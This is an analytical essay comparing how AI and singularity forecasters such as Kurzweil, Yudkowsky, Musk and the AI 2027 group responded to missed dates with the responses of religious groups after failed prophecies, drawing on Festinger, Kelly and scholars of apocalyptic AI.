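AI forecasters have responded to missed dates in many of the same ways as religious groups. The main exception is recruiting harder after a date fails, the response that made the studies of religious groups famous. Nobody has shown that any AI forecaster did this.

### The eight responses, forecaster by forecaster

The table shows whether each forecaster responded in the eight ways found in religious groups. "Yes" means someone documented the response after a date had passed, and "early" means the response came before the date. "Disputed" means people disagree or the evidence fits two readings. "Unknown" means too little evidence survives, and "none found" means the forecaster went on discussing the subject without responding in this way. "Not due" applies to the *AI 2027* group, whose main date has not yet passed.

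| Response | Good | Vinge | Clemmensen | Yudkowsky | Kurzweil | *AI 2027* group | Musk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People leave | No group | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not due | Unknown |
| 2. Admitting the error | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Disputed | Yes | None found |
| 3. Setting a new date | Early | Unknown | Unknown | Disputed | Yes | Early | Yes |
| 4. Claiming a non-literal success | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None found | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
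| 5. Blaming human error or an unmet condition | Unknown | Early | Unknown | Early | None found | Early | None found |
| 6. Denying that the date was firm | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Disputed | Yes | Early | None found |
| 7. Silence | Unknown | Disputed | Unknown | Disputed | None found | None found | Yes |
| 8. Recruiting more | No group | Unknown | Unknown | Disputed | Unknown | Not due | Unknown |

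Some entries needed a judgement. Kurzweil marked a few of his predictions wrong, but critics thought he admitted far too little. He set a new date for defeating ageing but has never moved his 2029 prediction. Yudkowsky avoids naming years, though his statement that AGI would arrive well before 2050 could count as a loose new date. His institute and blog attracted many more people after 2008, but they were recruiting them to prevent what the institute had once tried to hasten.

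The table's entries depend on what was published and recorded, so they don't rank the forecasters by honesty. Kurzweil and the *AI 2027* group have many entries because they published detailed predictions and then discussed them. Good and Clemmensen look blameless because hardly any record survives. The first row is nearly empty because nobody counted the people who left.

### Where the responses look most alike

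Kurzweil and Nellie Cain of the Universal Link both kept their predicted dates by changing what had been due to happen. Cain said the event had been an outpouring of spiritual energy, which nobody could observe. Kurzweil kept his prediction observable but reduced what it required, counting running shoes as computers embedded in clothing. Anyone can check whether a shoe contains a chip, so his reading is testable, but it is also very easy to satisfy. IEEE Spectrum summed up his attitude to people who disagreed as "the rest of the world is wrong".

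A generous reading of past predictions can also affect the next forecast. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) suggests that the 86% score Kurzweil gave himself may explain his quiet confidence in later predictions, "even when they seem outrageous".

Another close parallel is the use of conditions to explain why a predicted disaster did not happen. Dorothy Martin waited until the saucers had failed to come before announcing that the light her group had spread had averted disaster. *AI 2027* stated in advance that its forecast assumed nobody would substantially slow AI development. If 2027 passes quietly, the group behind it may be able to say that the danger receded because people listened to them, but they would need evidence. Outsiders could see an international agreement or a laboratory full of idle chips, but they could not check a claim that the warnings had made companies more careful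 in private. That claim would be much closer to Martin's.

Musk's announcement that "we have entered the Singularity" resembles Hiram Edson's belief that Christ had begun a new stage of his work in heaven on the day Miller predicted. Both men said that a process had started, which is hard to disprove unless the speaker also says what should happen next and when. Edson set no time for Christ's return. Musk did better, because later that month he gave the end of 2027 as the latest date for an AI smarter than any human. He may also be right that a slow transition has begun, since few people would notice the start of one.

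Silence is harder to interpret, because people may say nothing out of embarrassment or because they never cared. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor argues that fears of technological doom normally end in silence. He writes that the public expected radioactive fallout, overpopulation, pollution and nuclear winter to destroy civilisation. In his account, people give an apocalypse twenty or thirty years and then "simply wander away from the subject", without anyone announcing that it is no longer expected.

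Landau-Taylor supports his claim that such fears fade after twenty or thirty years with examples rather than polls or counts of articles, so the figure is an impression. The singularity fits the pattern badly. Vinge's thirty-year deadline passed in 2023, just when the public was becoming much more interested in superhuman AI. Landau-Taylor could reply that the fear became popular only after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, in which case he should expect it to fade in the 2040s.

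Critics have accused Kurzweil of partial silence about his 2029 prediction. Mind Matters' *Failed Prophecies of the Big “AI Takeover” Come at a Cost* (2021) quotes Jeffrey Funk and Gary Smith, who wrote in Slate that he talked more about 2045 as 2029 came closer. That would be a mild form of postponement, but he was still repeating the 2029 date in September 2026.

### Better reasoning, or failure that is harder to see?

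Most AI forecasters gave ranges or probabilities, while Martin and Miller named days. Landau-Taylor thinks this protects the forecasters, because the most careful thinkers describe their fears only as possible scenarios and so are "never publicly proven wrong" when nothing happens. One of his examples is Ajeya Cotra's long 2020 analysis of when AI would transform the world. To simplify the analysis, it assumed a route to such AI that Cotra called relatively unrealistic. Another example is the note that the *AI 2027* group added about its title.

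A single miss is hard to see when the forecast is a probability. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 35% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, another gives it 5%, and you think each is equally likely to be the better guide. The first is then giving a 65% chance that AGI won't arrive by that date, and the second 95%. If it doesn't arrive, the chance that the first is the better guide falls only from 50% to 41%. But if they give the same probabilities for five unrelated events and none of them happens, that chance falls to 13%.

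Giving probabilities is therefore better reasoning when forecasters publish the numbers and someone tallies the results. Good's "more probable than not" and Musk's "probably" gave them much of the same protection against being proved wrong, but included no numbers that anyone could score.

Landau-Taylor's stronger complaint is that activists and journalists drop the caveats, partly to tell a better story, while the original thinkers are usually happy to lend their authority to the popular version. The public then remembers a failed prophecy, while the forecaster remembers an unlikely outcome that did not occur.

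Public scoring by insiders may be less of an improvement than it looks, because religious groups have checked their records too. Mrs. Shepard's congregation reviewed its prophecies after leaving its fallout shelters and concluded that they had not been wrong. Such a review is worth little if the reviewers decide afterwards what the predictions meant and nobody else can challenge them.

Armstrong's gradings of Kurzweil were better protected against bias because many volunteers did the marking. The Singularity Institute paid for the collection of predictions that Armstrong and Sotala used to criticise AI forecasts, even though the institute had made such forecasts itself. Armstrong and Sotala later accepted a correction from Katja Grace, who belonged to the same community. The studies of religious groups describe nothing like this. These examples are probably the best evidence that the singularity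 and AI risk communities reasoned better than the religious groups, though most of the graders were insiders and the *AI 2027* group chose how to weight its own results.

Giving up a date before it passes, which also looks like good reasoning, resembles what some mediums have done. Kelly found that Neva Dell Hunter, a Detroit-area medium and friendly rival of Martin's, had warned people not to give weight to any specific date for a flood. Hunter later predicted that a saucer would come in May 1955. Within two years of her failed flood prediction, Martin told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour, citing the New Testament.

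Yudkowsky's current position is similar in that he expects a catastrophe but declines to say when. In Horgan's interview with him, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he said that even if he could decree any law he liked, people would still be working to "an unknown deadline". Unlike Martin, who began saying the hour was unknown after her predicted flood failed to come, Yudkowsky gave up his dates before most of them had passed.

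But a person who names no date can't miss one, and a forecaster who always revises a forecast a few months before its date will never have one expire. Scoring each forecast as it stood on the day it was made avoids the second problem. This is possible with the *AI 2027* group's published medians, but not with an unknown deadline.

Few AI forecasters sacrificed anything for a particular year. Charles Laughead lost his job for promoting the flood Martin predicted too aggressively, whereas Clemmensen kept saving for a retirement he didn't expect to need. Hedging like this is sensible for someone who might be wrong, but it also means that forecasters lose little by naming a date carelessly, and that other people can't be sure how strongly they believed it. Some people have made larger commitments, but to the general idea. Someone who has spent twenty years working on AI risk has committed a great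 deal to the danger being real but not to its arriving in 2008, so no single date can test that commitment.

Finally, a forecaster can be mostly right even if superintelligence arrives later than predicted. Allowing for some delay is reasonable because forecasters like Kurzweil claimed that a gradual process would lead to it, and anyone can check between predicted dates whether that process is continuing. Martin's followers had no way to measure whether a flood was getting closer. But the allowance needs a cutoff date, and Kurzweil's supporters mostly haven't set one, although Vinge set his at 2030.

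### Festinger's five conditions

Festinger, Riecken and Schachter expected believers to recruit harder after a failed prediction only if five conditions held. None of the AI cases clearly meets all five.

One condition is **conviction that affects what people do**. Yudkowsky met it in 2000, when he co-founded an institute to build the machine he was predicting. Kurzweil meets it too. In *The Cult of Kurzweil*, published in Religion Dispatches, the religion scholar Robert Geraci writes that the movement around Kurzweil encourages bodily practices, most of them meant to keep a person alive until minds can be uploaded. Clemmensen was sure of his date but didn't act on it. Vinge called the singularity only the most likely of several scenarios.

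Founding an institute or giving up another career is hard to undo, but an institute could continue even if every predicted date proved wrong. Kurzweil's public and binding bet with Mitch Kapor does depend on a particular year, though $20,000 is a small stake for a successful inventor.

Clemmensen's prediction of 2006 and the institute's prediction of 2020 were specific enough for events to clearly refute. The *AI 2027* forecast is not, because the group gave no final date and "AGI" can mean several things.

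**Recognising the refutation.** Nobody claimed that superintelligence had arrived by 2006 or 2020. But a missed date causes dissonance only in people who still believe the prediction when the date passes. Yudkowsky no longer did, and nobody knows whether Clemmensen did. Kurzweil still believed in his list of predictions for 2009 but denied that most of them had failed.

**Support from other believers.** These communities gave their members plenty of support for the general idea but much less for particular years. Clemmensen joked that he had perhaps one ally. The singularitarians of 2000 had more allies, since their dates were close together. Members also faced criticism from one another, which Martin's followers never did. Hanson and Finney questioned the dates on the same list where people proposed them.

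Festinger's theory did not predict a recruiting surge in these communities, so the lack of one is not evidence against it. For the same reason, the theory can't explain why the communities continued. The early singularitarians might have been a good test of the theory if they had still believed in their dates in 2020.

### Scholars and believers who drew the comparison

Most scholars who have compared these movements with religion have studied their beliefs rather than what members do after a date passes. Geraci calls the outlook of Hans Moravec and Kurzweil *Apocalyptic AI*. Geraci and Robinson explain in a journal introduction that he compared their popular science books with ancient Jewish and Christian writings, including 4 Ezra, 2 Baruch and the Book of Revelation, and concluded that the modern books had borrowed the structure of the ancient ones. The ancient writers divided the universe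 between good and evil and expected God to replace this world with a perfect one, where the righteous would have new bodies. In the modern version, evolution or technology takes God's place, and machines provide the bodies. Geraci also says the movement has sacred books, and names Moravec's *Mind Children* and Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*.

Amarnath Amarasingam went further in *Transcending Technology* (2008) and argued that futurology is a new religious movement. He cited its charismatic leaders, authoritative texts and ideas of salvation. He then assumed that the futurologists' predictions would come true and asked whether futurology could attract believers, using rational choice theory, which treats religions as competitors in a market. He concluded that it would seriously challenge traditional religion if the science worked. A missed date would matter to this argument only because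 the movement would have failed to provide what it offered believers.

Hughes, in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, explains the resemblance by tracing transhumanism to a very old wish to transform human life. Before the Enlightenment, people could pursue that wish only through religion and magic. Afterwards they could also use science, and the secular and religious movements influenced each other and often fought. On this account, transhumanism and Christianity can share hopes without one being a disguised form of the other. CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* (2017), an entry in a reference work on apocalyptic movements, similarly describes a secular belief that technology will perfect the world or destroy humanity.

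*The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a chapter in a book edited by Beth Singler and Fraser Watts, comes closer to the question of dates. It argues that human-level AI "always seems to be in the future", so AI can be seen as a "millenarian project". This is a weak reason, because the same is true of any unfinished project. The claim would be more interesting if the same people kept postponing AI by the same amount, but the collections of forecasts have not established that. The chapter also says that millenarian groups have flourished in societies under stress because they promise rescue from outside. This might explain why the idea of superintelligence is appealing, but not why anyone chose 2006 or 2029.

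The most direct comparison with a failed prophecy came in May 2011. Harold Camping, a Christian preacher, had announced that true believers would be taken to heaven on the 21st. The day before, First Things' *The Rapture and the Singularity Have Much in Common* (2011) asked whether the singularity was "merely a materialist version of the Rapture". It argued that both were supposed to happen at a specific moment. It also argued that both rested on faith, which the New Testament's letter to the Hebrews calls "the evidence of things not seen", but that definition covers almost any belief about the future.

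On the 21st, Hans Elde, a transhumanist about to start university, made the comparison in *Irrational Certainty* (2011), an article on Singularity Weblog. He began with jokes about the mansions he would occupy once the Christians had gone. He then asked "Where's my computer clothing?", referring to a talk in which Kurzweil had said that by 2010 computers would disappear into clothing and images would be written directly onto people's retinas.

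Elde still agreed with Kurzweil that technology would transform humanity, but the certainty of the predictions troubled him. Kurzweil said without disclaimers that things *would* happen at particular times, and Elde had met transhumanists online who shouted down anyone who disagreed. He thought every failed prediction damaged the movement's credibility. He didn't distinguish between Camping, who had predicted a single event, and Kurzweil, who had made many predictions, some of which had come true. But his complaint was about how people made predictions, which they could change without giving up their belief in the singularity.

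### Does the likeness count against the forecasts?

Whether a computer can surpass human intelligence depends on computers and intelligence, not on why people hope or fear that it will. Similarly, myths and religious stories described human flight long before anyone built an aeroplane, but they were no evidence that aeroplanes were impossible. Amarasingam did not try to refute the futurologists, and Landau-Taylor says that people should judge each predicted apocalypse on its technical merits.

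*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, which appeared on a forum for effective altruists, compares evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers. The writer worries that religious narratives have led the philosopher Toby Ord to overrate the danger of AI relative to climate change. Including climate scientists makes the comparison more useful because they also warn of disaster. If the form of a warning were enough to discredit it, their warnings would fail along with the evangelicals', so the difference in credibility has to come from the evidence.

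Philosophers have also called belief in the singularity *fideism*, meaning belief that rests on faith without adequate argument. This related charge doesn't rely on any resemblance to the Rapture. They argue that believers have neither a proof from secure premises nor a good empirical case, though they accept that the singularity may still come.

Vinge answered in 2012 that people planning for new technology can rarely meet such standards, and should instead compare several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He conceded that some people working towards the singularity might be fideists. He didn't mind, because he thought entrepreneurs without any faith would fail less often but also invent less. This is a good defence of working on an uncertain project, but it doesn't justify predicting a date with confidence.

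The likeness to religion makes a prediction's popularity weaker evidence that it is true. Landau-Taylor thinks people have wanted stories about technology destroying civilisation since the First World War, and that such stories spread even when the arguments have large gaps. If a false warning would spread as widely as a true one, its popularity doesn't help anyone tell which it is. The same applies to hopeful predictions, which gives readers a reason to look at how a forecaster arrived at a date and ignore how many people believe in it.

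### Why these communities survived

If Kelly is right that most religious groups end after a failed prediction, the AI communities were unusual in surviving, and cognitive dissonance is a poor explanation for their survival. Before Kelly's work, someone comparing AI forecasters with religious groups could assume that dissonance made disappointed believers defend their beliefs, and that groups normally survived as a result.

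Part of the answer may be that the AI communities are a biased sample, as Kelly says the religious groups are. The best documented AI communities lasted, or had members who later started something that did. Nobody has counted the 1990s discussion groups that expected a singularity and dissolved.

Departures can also make a group look more convinced. Yudkowsky once described this process, using *When Prophecy Fails* as a source. Suppose five members of a group think its central belief is 90% likely and five think it is 30% likely, for an average of 60%. If four of the doubters leave, the average rises to 80% although nobody has changed their mind. Kelly's findings remove one of Yudkowsky's main examples, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on it. The process could explain growing conviction in a shrinking group, but it can't explain the AI risk community's response, because that community grew.

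Melton's view that a prediction is only one part of what holds a group together fits these communities better. The Extropians had many other things to discuss and never agreed on a date. By 2008 Yudkowsky's institute had turned from hastening superintelligence to making it safe, so each year without superintelligence gave it more time for that work.

Kelly's distinction between widely accepted authorities and personal revelation may also help. AI forecasters appealed to trends in computing that anyone could look up. When Moravec's date failed, other people could reject his estimate of the brain's computing power, keep his data and try again, much as Miller's followers kept the Book of Daniel. A public source of evidence can therefore keep a mistaken forecast alive, because people can recalculate from it endlessly. But computing data can also show that a calculation was wrong, as they did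 when hardware became as fast as Moravec thought necessary and no machine mind appeared.

The communities continued through 2006 and 2008, despite little news to encourage someone who had expected a superintelligence by then. Their mixed interests and the institute's new purpose explain this better than progress in AI, which is the most obvious explanation but came too late. By 2020, when the institute's range ended, AI had improved enough to make the general expectation more believable, even though the prediction had failed.

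The communities also helped cause that progress. Palladium notes that Yudkowsky's predictions of imminent superintelligence ironically inspired Sam Altman, Musk, Dario Amodei and others to create the laboratories now building advanced AI. Unlike Martin's followers, who could do nothing to bring the flood closer, people who read the singularity forecasts could raise money, hire researchers and try to make them come true, and some did.
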